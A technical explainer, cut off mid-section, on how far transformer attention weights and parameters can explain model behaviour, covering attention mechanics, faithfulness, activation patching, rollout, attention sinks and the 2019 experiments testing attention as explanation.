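# How completely attention weights and parameters can explain neural network behaviour

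## Attention weights, parameters and what it means to explain a network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training adjusts them gradually until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes the resulting procedure by hand, so nobody knows in advance what it is. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this difficulty by saying that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn. Interpretability researchers try to find out what the procedure is. Those in the mechanistic branch study the steps between input and output, while those in other branches may look only at the output.

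Most current language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced for translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. Its characteristic part is attention, which lets the network draw differing amounts of information from other words as it processes each word. These amounts are numbers between 0 and 1 that can be shown as a heat map over a sentence. To many researchers, the maps looked like an explanation of the network's behaviour. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that, as a side benefit, attention "could yield more interpretable models", and they printed examples that seemed to follow the syntax of the sentence. By 2019 other researchers were disputing whether such maps explain much. Meanwhile, researchers in a separate line of work, which began with image networks, were trying to reverse-engineer the algorithms that training had encoded in the parameters.

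### One forward pass

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. In the decoder-only transformer, the kind behind GPT-style language models, a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives "ing" and "pre" as typical tokens; common words get a token of their own. Each token has an index in a fixed vocabulary, and the index picks out a vector, its embedding, from a large matrix. In the smaller model of Vaswani and colleagues, each embedding was 512 numbers long. The network usually adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, because otherwise it would ignore the order of the tokens.

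The sum is the start of the residual stream, the vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds its result to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. At any depth, it is the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers.

Each layer has two halves. The attention half consists of several heads, which run in parallel. A head multiplies the vector at the current position by one matrix to get a query. It multiplies the vector at every position up to and including the current one by two further matrices, which gives a key and a value for each. The match between query and key determines how much of each value the head takes. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*,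 lightly simplified, the head's output at position *i* is

$$h_i=\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,x_j W_V W_O,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{k\le i}\exp(s_{ik})},\qquad s_{ij}=\frac{(x_iW_Q)(x_jW_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}.$$

Here $x_i$ is the residual-stream vector at position *i*, written as a row of $d$ numbers, after a normalisation step that rescales it. $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are the matrices that produce queries, keys and values. Each has $d$ rows and $d_h$ columns, where $d_h$, the dimension of the head, is much smaller than $d$. $W_O$ turns the result back into a vector of length $d$. The score $s_{ij}$ measures how well the query at *i* matches the key at *j*, and $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight from *i* to *j*. The index *k* runs over all the positions that position *i* can attend to.

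The middle expression is the softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. For instance, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become attention weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The dot products are divided by $\sqrt{d_h}$ because they grow with the number of entries in the vectors, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would make the gradients used in training extremely small.

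In the formula, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ matter only through the product $W_QW_K^{\top}$. This is the query-key matrix, and it determines where the head attends. $W_V$ and $W_O$ likewise matter only through $W_VW_O$, the output-value matrix, which determines what the head moves. (The literature often calls the two products the "QK circuit" and the "OV circuit".)

The other half of the layer is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which processes each position separately. One matrix expands the position's vector, from 512 numbers to 2,048 in the model above. A simple nonlinear function then transforms each number; in that model, it sets negative numbers to zero. A second matrix returns the result to the original length, and the layer adds it to the residual stream. The 2,048 units in the middle are the neurons.

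After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the final vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Because every part of the network only adds to the residual stream, Ferrando and colleagues can write the logits as a sum, with one term for each head, one for each MLP layer and one for the original embedding. However, each later part computes its term from what the earlier parts added, so changing an early term can change the later ones too.

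### Parameters, attention weights and other activations

The literature uses the word "weight" for two kinds of number in this process. The entries of the matrices are parameters, which training fixes and which stay the same for every input. "Weight" on its own means a parameter. The network computes attention weights anew for each input and then discards them. With 512-number vectors and a head dimension of 64, for example, the four matrices of one head hold 131,072 parameters. On a ten-token prompt, the same head computes 55 attention weights, and it computes new ones for the next prompt. The full table of one head's attention weights on one input is its attention pattern.

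Attention weights are activations, which are any intermediate numbers or vectors that the network computes on the way to an output. The queries, keys and values, the outputs of the neurons, and the residual stream at every depth are also activations, but an attention pattern contains none of them.

In the notation of *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), θ stands for all the parameters and *x* for the input. The activations of layer 1 depend only on *x* and θ, those of layer 2 depend only on layer 1's activations and θ, and so on up to the output. The functions that compute them are also known. Phuong and Hutter fit a whole GPT-style transformer, including its training and use, into fewer than 50 lines of pseudocode. The architecture, parameters and input exactly determine the probabilities of the next token, and chance enters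 only if a program then draws a token at random from them. In this sense, Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, calls neural networks complete causal graphs, which fully explain how any valid input becomes an output.

Even so, a person who opens the parameter file learns almost nothing from it. Elhage and colleagues trained transformers with one attention layer and no MLP, and multiplied out the matrices until each entry showed either how strongly one token attends to another or how much attending to a given token raises the score of some next token. This fully explained the algorithm, but with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single table for a single head has around 2.5 billion entries, "far too much there for one to hold the model in their head". They compare the result to understanding a large database, where one can know exactly what a query does and still have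 little idea what the database contains. Larger networks are even harder to understand, because their layers build on one another and because superposition (the storing of more features than there are neurons) makes a single neuron serve several purposes.

Having all the information about a network is therefore different from having an explanation of it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some practical goal such as controlling it. This definition depends mainly on the phrase "knowledge of its mechanisms", because someone who runs a copy of the parameter file can predict every output perfectly without understanding anything about how the network works.

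### What an explanation has to achieve

An explanation can be convincing but false. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but the highlights would be unrelated to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, since people who could judge whether an explanation was faithful would not need it.

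Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that a strictly faithful explanation will ever be found. They argue that an explanation is an approximation, so it loses information and must depart from the model on some input. This seems a fair prediction about large networks, but the argument is not quite conclusive, because a network may do something simple in a roundabout way, and a short account could then match all of its outputs. Their practical advice is to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may be high for one task or region of inputs and low for another.

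How strong a claim a finding supports depends on how the researcher obtained it. Joshi and colleagues apply a ranking from the theory of causation to refusal, when a chatbot declines a harmful request. If a simple classifier can predict from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse, the finding is an association. It shows that the information is present in the layer, but not that the network uses it. If altering those activations changes the rate of refusal, the finding comes from an intervention and is stronger evidence. It still doesn't show that the altered part is *the* refusal mechanism, and it holds only for the conditions tested. A counterfactual claim is about one occasion, for example that a specific change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt it had complied with. Looking at an attention pattern yields only associations, and Kadem and Zheng (2026) classify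 it the same way in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. The most common intervention is ablation, which means removing or replacing part of the network to see how the output changes.

There is some disagreement about counterfactual claims, which are at the top of this ranking. Joshi and colleagues consider them largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, while Mueller points out that counterfactuals are easy to obtain in a network because every activation can be edited. Much of this disagreement probably arises because they have different claims in mind. Rerunning a prompt with one activation changed shows what that change would have done, but not whether the activation represented "harmfulness" or something that usually accompanies it.

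Even a clean intervention may leave it unclear what a part of a network does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite an example from neuroscience. A zebra finch's singing breaks down at once when experimenters briefly silence a certain song region in its brain, yet the bird recovers when they destroy the region permanently. The sudden silencing had disturbed downstream circuits. Ablating part of a network carries the same risk, because the measured effect combines what the part does with how everything downstream reacts to its loss.

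Activation patching can test whether activations are sufficient or necessary for a behaviour, depending on the direction of the patch. As Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe it in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a researcher runs the network on a clean prompt that produces the behaviour and a corrupted prompt that does not, then copies selected activations from one run into the other. The clean activations are sufficient if they restore the behaviour in the corrupted run, and necessary if replacing them with corrupted ones breaks it in the clean run. Neither result implies the other. Mueller illustrates how a cause can be sufficient without being necessary with a stock example from philosophy, in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle and either rock alone would shatter it. The bottle still breaks if one rock is taken away, so a test that removes one cause at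 a time would find neither.

The last distinction is between partial and complete explanations. A partial explanation accounts for some of the steps, parts or inputs involved in a behaviour. A complete explanation is one from which the behaviour can be derived over a stated set of inputs, with nothing important left out. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish asking why a model made one particular decision from asking how it solves a whole class of problems. A correct answer to the first question may not explain what the model does on the next prompt. Conversely, an effect that holds on average over many prompts may be absent on a particular one. The choice of prompts also limits which parts an experiment can detect. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can locate the parts that handle the person, but it will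 miss any part that makes the answer a country, since that part does the same thing in both runs. Any completeness score therefore depends on which inputs are chosen and whether effects are averaged over them.

One of their toy networks shows how an account can be sufficient but incomplete. The network continues "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the mixture of the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". If we run the network on random English words and paste in only the value this neuron had on the original prompt, the network outputs "Prize" again, so the neuron's activation is sufficient for the output. This test misses the head and the two embeddings because the pasted value already contains their effects, but patching in the other direction shows that all of them are necessary.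 Someone who knew only about the neuron could say what happens once it is active, but not whether "World Peace" would activate it.

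## What an attention pattern records and what it leaves out

In the formula for a head's output, each attention weight $a_{ij}$ multiplies a transformed vector, $x_jW_VW_O$. Writing this vector as $f(x_j)$ shortens the formula to

$$h_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,f(x_j).$$

The attention pattern shows only the $a_{ij}$, the proportions in which the head mixed its ingredients, and not what the ingredients were.

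### How much a token contributes

A token with a low attention weight can contribute more to a head's output than one with a high weight. Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.9 and another a weight of 0.1, so that the first looks nine times as important on a heat map. If the first token's transformed vector has length 0.2 and the second's has length 4, the first adds a vector of length 0.18 to the output and the second adds one of length 0.4, which is more than twice as long.

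Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measured the length of each whole term, $\lVert a_{ij}f(x_j)\rVert$, instead of $a_{ij}$ alone. They applied this norm-based analysis to BERT, an older language model in which every position can attend to every other, using 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT's heads give very large attention weights to the separator, a token that only marks where a paragraph ends, and that changing these weights hardly affected the model's predictions. The lengths showed that this was because heads collect almost nothing from the separator. The more attention a head gave the separator, the shorter the separator's transformed vector tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.69 (−1 would mean exactly opposite orders, and 0 no relation), compared with −0.06 for ordinary words.

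Common words showed a similar effect. The more frequent a word was, the shorter its transformed vector, but its attention weight was almost unrelated to its frequency. BERT therefore reduces the influence of common words by shortening their vectors, which attention maps cannot show.

The correction also helped with a practical task, matching each English word in a translation to its German counterpart. Kobayashi and colleagues tested this on German-to-English translation models they had trained. Choosing the German word with the largest attention weight gave an error rate of 29.8% in the best layer, and choosing the word with the longest term gave 25.0%. A standard alignment program had an error rate of 28.4%, and a better one had 21.0%. The layer with the longest terms on average was also the most accurate, so a user could have chosen that layer without knowing the correct matches.

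Length is still an incomplete measure because it ignores direction. Two long vectors can point in opposite directions and cancel, and a long vector may make little difference if later layers don't use its direction. Length also doesn't show whether a token made the model's answer more or less likely.

### Whether a token raises or lowers the output

Attention weights are never negative, but the vector that a head moves can either raise or lower a logit. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, give the example of a review that contains both "good service" and "horrible garbage". A classifier labels the review negative. Both phrases may receive a lot of attention, but "good service" counts against that label, and the attention weights don't show this.

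Their test of polarity takes the token to which an explanation gives its largest score (in absolute value), removes it, and measures the change in the model's confidence in its original answer:

$$\Delta C=p(\hat y\mid x)-p(\hat y\mid x\text{ without the token}).$$

If the score was positive, confidence should fall, which makes $\Delta C$ positive. A violation occurs when the score and $\Delta C$ have opposite signs. These are the average violation rates:

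| Explanation | Recurrent and convolutional models with attention | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Raw attention weights | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Norm-based scores | 24.4% | 42.3% |
| Attention weight × gradient, one layer | 6.9% | 28.7% |
| Attention weight × gradient, all layers | not tested | 21.2% |

In transformers, raw attention weights did barely better than random scores. They contained some information about the size of each token's effect, with a rank correlation of 0.36 compared with 0 for random scores, but almost no information about the direction of that effect.

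The methods that did best multiply each attention weight by a gradient, which is the rate at which the output score changes as that attention weight increases. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, derive this product from a first-order approximation of the output,

$$g(A)\approx\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial A_{ij}},$$

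where *A* is one head's attention pattern and *g* is the rest of the network, up to the score for one answer. The gradient can be negative, so the product can be too. But calculating it requires the transformed vectors and every later layer, so the improvement comes from information that the pattern doesn't contain.

The fact that attention weights are never negative seems to be only part of the problem, although Liu and colleagues attribute much of it to this. In their results on one set of questions about images, raw attention weights had a violation rate of 40%, and multiplying them by the full gradient reduced it to 6%. Keeping only the gradient's sign gave 27%, and keeping only its size gave 25%, even though the resulting scores are all positive. The size must have helped by changing which token scored highest.

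The near-random result for transformers comes from two models that answer questions about images, so it may not hold for large language models. The result also depends on what "removing" a token means. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that every score of this kind depends on such a choice. Liu and colleagues averaged over three versions (deleting the token, setting the attention weights on it to zero, and replacing it with a placeholder), and they acknowledge that relying on removal still limits the test.

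### Different patterns with the same output

If a head can attend to three positions whose transformed vectors are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3, the pattern (0, 1, 0) outputs 2. The pattern (0.5, 0, 0.5) also outputs 2, although it gives the second token no weight. The softmax never produces an exact zero, but (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) gives 2 as well. The rest of the network receives the same number in each case, so its prediction cannot depend on which pattern the head used.

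Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that this happens in real heads whenever the input is long enough. Let *T* be the matrix whose *n* rows are the transformed vectors, so that a row of attention weights *a* gives the output *aT*. Each row of *T* is computed linearly from one of the head's value vectors, which have only $d_h$ entries, so *T* has rank at most $d_h$. If *n* is larger than $d_h$, some nonzero row *b* satisfies *bT* = 0, and adding *b* to *a* leaves the output unchanged.

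The new attention weights must also add up to 1, so the entries of *b* must add up to 0. This adds one more equation, so a nonzero solution is guaranteed only when *n* is greater than $d_h+1$. The new weights must also stay non-negative. Softmax makes every original weight positive, so adding a small enough multiple of *b* keeps them all above zero. In the example, *b* is (0.5, −1, 0.5). BERT's heads have a dimension of 64, so on a 128-token input the attention weights can change in at least 63 independent directions without affecting the output.

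The proof shows that the output doesn't determine the head's pattern, though anyone can read the actual pattern off during the forward pass. This supports the critics in the 2019 dispute over attention as explanation, who had found alternative patterns by experiment. However, *b* may lead to patterns that the head could never produce. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that attention weights come from matching queries with keys, so whether they are unique also depends on the size of the keys. With short keys, a head can produce only a limited range of patterns on a long input.

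Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the pattern that has no effect. The rows *b* with *bT* = 0 form a space, called the left null space of *T*, and "effective attention" is what remains of *a* after subtracting its projection onto that space:

$$a^{\perp}=a-\mathrm{proj}_{\{b\,:\,bT=0\}}(a).$$

In the example, (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) both reduce to (1/7, 2/7, 3/7), which again gives 2. In BERT, effective attention matched raw attention on inputs shorter than 64 tokens and diverged from it as inputs grew longer. Effective attention also lacked the peak on the separator in the middle layers, which agrees with what Kobayashi and colleagues found from vector lengths.

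Effective attention is hard to interpret. The three fractions add up to 6/7 instead of 1, and in other cases some entries are negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) offers a different projection that keeps the entries a probability distribution. A more basic difficulty is that effective attention gives the third token the largest share even when the head's pattern was (0, 1, 0), which takes nothing from that token. Effective attention is a standard representative of all the patterns with the same output, so it can't show which tokens the head's information came from.

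### Tracing attention through several layers

In the first layer, attending to position 5 means attending to the fifth token. In later layers, the vector at position 5 also contains information that earlier heads added from other positions. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much of each vector in BERT still came from the token at its own position. The median share was 30.6% after the first layer and 10.7% after the last, and in the last two layers some other token was the largest contributor at 30% of positions. Even so, a simple linear map could identify 93% of the original tokens from the last layer's vectors.

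Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, give two methods for tracing attention back to the input tokens. Both start by averaging the attention patterns of all heads in layer $\ell$, which gives a matrix $\bar A^{(\ell)}$. They then mix in the identity matrix *I* to represent the residual stream, which carries each position's vector forward. Attention rollout multiplies the resulting matrices together:

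$$\hat A^{(\ell)}=\tfrac12\bar A^{(\ell)}+\tfrac12 I,\qquad R^{(\ell)}=\hat A^{(\ell)}R^{(\ell-1)},\qquad R^{(0)}=I.$$

The entry $R^{(\ell)}_{ij}$ estimates how much of input token *j* is present at position *i* after layer $\ell$. Suppose that in layer 1 the second position attends only to the first, and the third attends only to itself. In layer 2, the third position attends only to the second. Its raw attention weight on the first position in layer 2 is therefore zero, but rollout assigns it 0.25 of the first token, 0.25 of the second and 0.5 of the third, because the second position already contained part of the first token after layer 1.

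Attention flow treats the same numbers as the capacities of pipes. Its score for an input token is the largest amount that could flow between that token and the chosen position:

$$F_{ij}=\max_{\varphi}\sum_{v}\varphi_{iv}\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le\varphi_{uv}\le\hat A_{uv},$$

where $\varphi_{uv}$ is the flow through the pipe between *u* and *v*, and every junction between the two ends must pass on exactly as much as it receives. In the example, all three tokens score 0.5. The scores needn't add up to 1, because the method calculates each as if the others were not using the pipes.

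Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In the last layer, the rank correlation with these drops was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. Raw attention from the first layer, where each position still represents its own token, scored almost as high, at 0.69. They also tested DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, on classifying the sentiment of sentences. Its last-layer correlations with gradient-based importance scores were only 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

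The weak results are not surprising given the methods' assumptions. Averaging treats all heads as equally important. The factor of one half assumes that the residual stream and the heads contribute equally at every position and layer. Both methods ignore the MLPs, and neither uses the output-value matrices, so the problems of size and sign remain. In the polarity test of Liu and colleagues, rollout had a violation rate of 43.4% on transformers. Rollout also produces the same map whichever answer is being explained, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes for images. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) makes the same criticism and adds that rollout leaves out the nonlinear parts of the network. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) still uses the method, but only to describe propagation through attention,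 which it does not equate with how the network's vectors change.

Unlike rollout, attention flow gives Shapley values, which divide a total among contributors in a way that satisfies several fairness conditions. Eggen and colleagues cite a proof of this, which also shows that raw attention weights cannot be Shapley values. But the total being divided is the flow through the graph of attention weights, not the model's prediction. The computation required also grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, and *AtMan* (2023) rules out flow for large language models for that reason.

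In GPT-style models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Both methods therefore favour early tokens, which are available to every later position, and Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for this. In *AtMan*, a version of rollout adapted to such a model scored an average precision of 23.1 at finding the relevant text in a question-answering task, compared with 73.7 for a method based on altering the attention and observing the output.

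### Attention sinks

The bias towards early tokens is especially severe because many heads in large language models send most of their attention to the first token, which is usually a marker that opens every text and has no meaning of its own. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examined Meta's Llama 3.1 models. In the largest, which has 405 billion parameters and 16,128 heads, the first token received an average attention weight of at least 0.8 in 78% of heads. The figure was 46% in the 8-billion-parameter version.

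A simple explanation is that the softmax forces a head to attend to something even when no token is relevant. Barbero and colleagues studied a head in Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the opening marker. The apostrophe had the longest value vector and the marker the shortest, so the head adds very little when the previous token isn't an apostrophe. A bright column at the marker on the heat map, like one at BERT's separator, therefore mostly means that the head is adding little.

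A model can still depend on an idle position. Barbero and colleagues trained small models in which the marker always came first, then removed it at test time. The share of heads with a sink fell from 91% to almost zero, and the prediction loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. Part of the increase in loss may be due to the unfamiliar input. But the attention that had gone to the marker also shifted to other tokens, so the heads mixed in information from them. In Gemma 7B, changing "greatest" to "best" in a prompt changed the vectors at other positions much more when the marker was missing. Barbero and colleagues conclude that sinks keep deep networks from mixing information across tokens too much.

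The identity of the first token hardly matters. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) placed every vocabulary item at the start of the input in seven models. More than 98% of the items developed the extreme activations that usually accompany sinks, though the same items rarely did so at later positions. The first position is special because it can attend only to itself, so, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains, attention never brings it anything from the other tokens.

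Researchers disagree somewhat about whether sinks are empty. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an analysis of models that process both images and text, according to which the sink holds structured, global information that affects the output. This can't be true of a fixed start marker in a GPT-style model, because its vector is the same for every prompt, but sinks also form on image patches later in the input. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) finds that in diffusion language models, which refine all positions over several steps, the sink moves between positions but is still the token with the smallest norm. We can't tell from an attention pattern alone whether a sink is empty, because its column looks the same either way.

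The purpose of attention sinks is also unsettled. Barbero and colleagues found almost no sinks in small models trained on 128-token texts and more in models trained on longer texts, as their explanation predicts. Sun and colleagues found that changing the maximum length from 256 to 4,096 tokens made little difference in models with 7 billion parameters. They saw sinks become rare only when they left the early positions of each text out of the training objective, which suggests to them that sinks help heads ignore distant text when nearby words are enough.

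Both accounts treat the sink as a way of turning a head down, and giving heads a more direct way to do this usually removes it. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) describes models in which each head's output passes through a gate, a set of multipliers that the network recalculates at each position. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) reports that the average attention weight on the first token was 4.8% in one of these models, compared with 46.7% without gates. Using a different measure, Sun and colleagues found that gates reduced their sink ratio from 46.0% to 4.5% without making predictions worse. A gate that ignored the input left the ratio at 42.2%. Rizwan and colleagues could not reproduce the effect in models of about one million parameters, so it may appear only in larger models.

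Developers already use gated attention in production models, including Kimi K3. Heat maps from these models should be less cluttered, but they omit one more factor. With a gate $g_i$ that multiplies each entry of the head's mixture of values, the output becomes

$$h_i=\Big(g_i\odot\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,x_jW_V\Big)W_O,$$

where $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. A head in such a model can give a meaningful word an attention weight of 0.9 and still pass on almost nothing, if its gate is close to zero.

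## Experiments on whether attention weights explain predictions

Attention weights might still identify the words responsible for a prediction if the factors they leave out matter little in practice. Three groups of researchers tested this in 2019. Their text classifiers mostly used a recurrent network, an older design that reads a text one word at a time and updates a running summary. A common version, the bidirectional LSTM, reads in both directions, so its vector for each word also contains information about the words on either side. A single attention layer then adds up these vectors in proportion to their attention weights, and the model makes its prediction from the total. Each text therefore gets only one row of attention weights, which makes it natural to interpret the words with the highest weights as responsible for the prediction.

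### Comparing attention with other measures of importance

If this reading is right, attention should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and moving attention to other words should change the prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested both predictions in *Attention is not Explanation*. They trained models on seven two-way classification tasks, including the sentiment of film reviews, the topic of news articles and diagnoses in hospital discharge summaries. They also trained models to answer questions and to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

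They compared attention weights with two other measures of each word's importance. The first was the gradient of the output with respect to the word's input, with the attention weights held fixed. The second, leave-one-out, was how much the output changed when the word was deleted. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On a large set of film reviews from IMDb, τ between attention and gradients averaged 0.37, so the two agreed on just over two thirds of pairs, compared with half by chance. Across all the tasks, average τ with attention ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 for leave-one-out.

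Agreement improved when a simple layer that processes each word separately replaced the recurrent network. The averages for gradients then ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. This suggests that the recurrent network caused much of the disagreement by mixing information from other words into each word's vector.

One objection is that long texts contain many irrelevant words, whose ranking is mostly noise, and that this lowers τ. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this problem. But noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, and their average τ with each other was more than 0.2 higher than either's with attention. Attention may still identify the few most important words correctly, since a score over the whole text wouldn't show this.

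### Searching for alternative attention weights

For their second test, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights of trained models but kept the word vectors the same. They first shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times. The typical change in the output was often small, even for texts where one word had received a large attention weight.

They then searched for the most different attention weights that would keep the prediction. For a text *x* with attention weights *a*, the search for a single alternative *ã* is

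$$\max_{\tilde a}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde a,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat y(x,\tilde a),\,\hat y(x,a)\big)\le\varepsilon.$$

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical attention weights and about 0.69 for two sets that fall on entirely different words. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute changes in the output probabilities. With two classes, this equals the size of the change in either class's probability. The limit on TVD, ε, was 0.01 for classification, so no class's probability could change by more than one percentage point.

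For many texts, the search found alternative attention weights that were close to the maximum distance from the originals. In one film review, the model gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive, and its attention highlighted "waste". The probability was still 0.01 with alternative weights that highlighted "was". Diabetes diagnosis was an exception. When the model predicted that a patient had the disease, changing the attention weights usually changed the output, probably because a few words in the record clearly indicated the diagnosis.

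### Removing attended items until the decision changes

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) independently ran a test that is easier for attention weights to pass. They tested only whether the weights identify the most important of the vectors that reach the attention layer, whatever those vectors contain. To remove a vector, they set its attention weight to zero and scaled up the other weights so that they still added up to 1. For example, if the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, removing the first vector changes them to 0, 0.6 and 0.4. They ran the test on topic classification and on three sets of reviews with five or ten possible ratings.

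Removing the item with the highest attention weight nearly always changed the output probabilities more than removing a random item. But the difference was often tiny, even when the two attention weights differed by as much as 0.4, and the model's decision rarely changed. One of the models tested attends first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences. It was tested on questions from Yahoo Answers, which average about six sentences. In 8.7% of cases, removing only the sentence with the highest weight changed the model's decision and removing only a random sentence did not. The reverse happened in 1.3% of cases, and in 89.6% neither removal changed the decision.

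Serrano and Smith suggest that several sentences may each be enough to reveal a topic such as sport, in which case removing only one of them has no effect on the decision. They therefore removed items cumulatively, starting with the highest ranked, until the decision changed. If a ranking is good, few removals should be enough. They compared the attention ranking with a random order, a ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight, and a ranking by the product of that gradient and the weight.

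The attention ranking often gave a smaller set than the random order, but usually a larger one than the gradient ranking. In 10 of the 16 models that mixed context into their word vectors, the gradient ranking gave a smaller set than the attention ranking on more than half of the texts. In all 16, it gave the smaller set at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. Ranking by the product of the two did slightly better in most cases. None of these rankings is guaranteed to give the smallest possible set, but any smaller set is enough to show that the attention ranking did not give the smallest one.

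Changing a model's decision also took a surprisingly large number of removals. Models that attended directly to all the words of a text often kept their decision until a large fraction of the words had been removed, and an explanation that lists hundreds of words is not much use. Decisions changed sooner in models whose vectors covered only a few neighbouring words, and sooner still in models whose vectors included no context. In the models without context, attention did about as well as the gradient, or better. So both 2019 studies found attention more informative when each vector represented only its own word.

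### Four tests of learned attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the search for alternative attention weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with all its others. Jain and Wallace replaced those weights directly, separately for each text, so they hadn't shown that any single trained model would produce the alternatives. Their search also had a great deal of freedom, because an average IMDb review has 179 tokens and the output is one number. It would be strange if only one set of attention weights led to that number.

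Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on bidirectional LSTMs. They first checked whether the models needed attention by training versions that gave every word the same attention weight and comparing F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. The score barely fell on two news tasks, from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934, but it fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task. They dropped both news tasks, concluding that a task can't test whether attention explains predictions if the model can do without attention.

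Next, they trained eight models from different random starting values to see how much attention normally varies. The models' attention weights agreed well on short film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) but varied widely for patients without diabetes. This variation makes the alternatives that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less remarkable. It is also a problem for anyone who wants to use the heat maps, since equally good models would produce different ones for the same patient.

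The third test transferred attention to a simpler model that sees each word in isolation. Wiegreffe and Pinter fixed its attention weights in advance and trained the rest. If the LSTM's attention weights identify informative words, the simpler model should benefit from them. These are its F1 scores:

| Source of the attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
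| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's attention weights were better than those the simple model learned for itself on all four tasks, so they are not arbitrary.

The last row comes from the fourth test, which repeated the search for alternatives but required a real model to produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an adversary to match the predictions $\hat y_b$ of an ordinary model while moving its own attention weights $a_a$ away from that model's $a_b$, with the loss

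$$\mathcal L=\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(a_a\,\|\,a_b).$$

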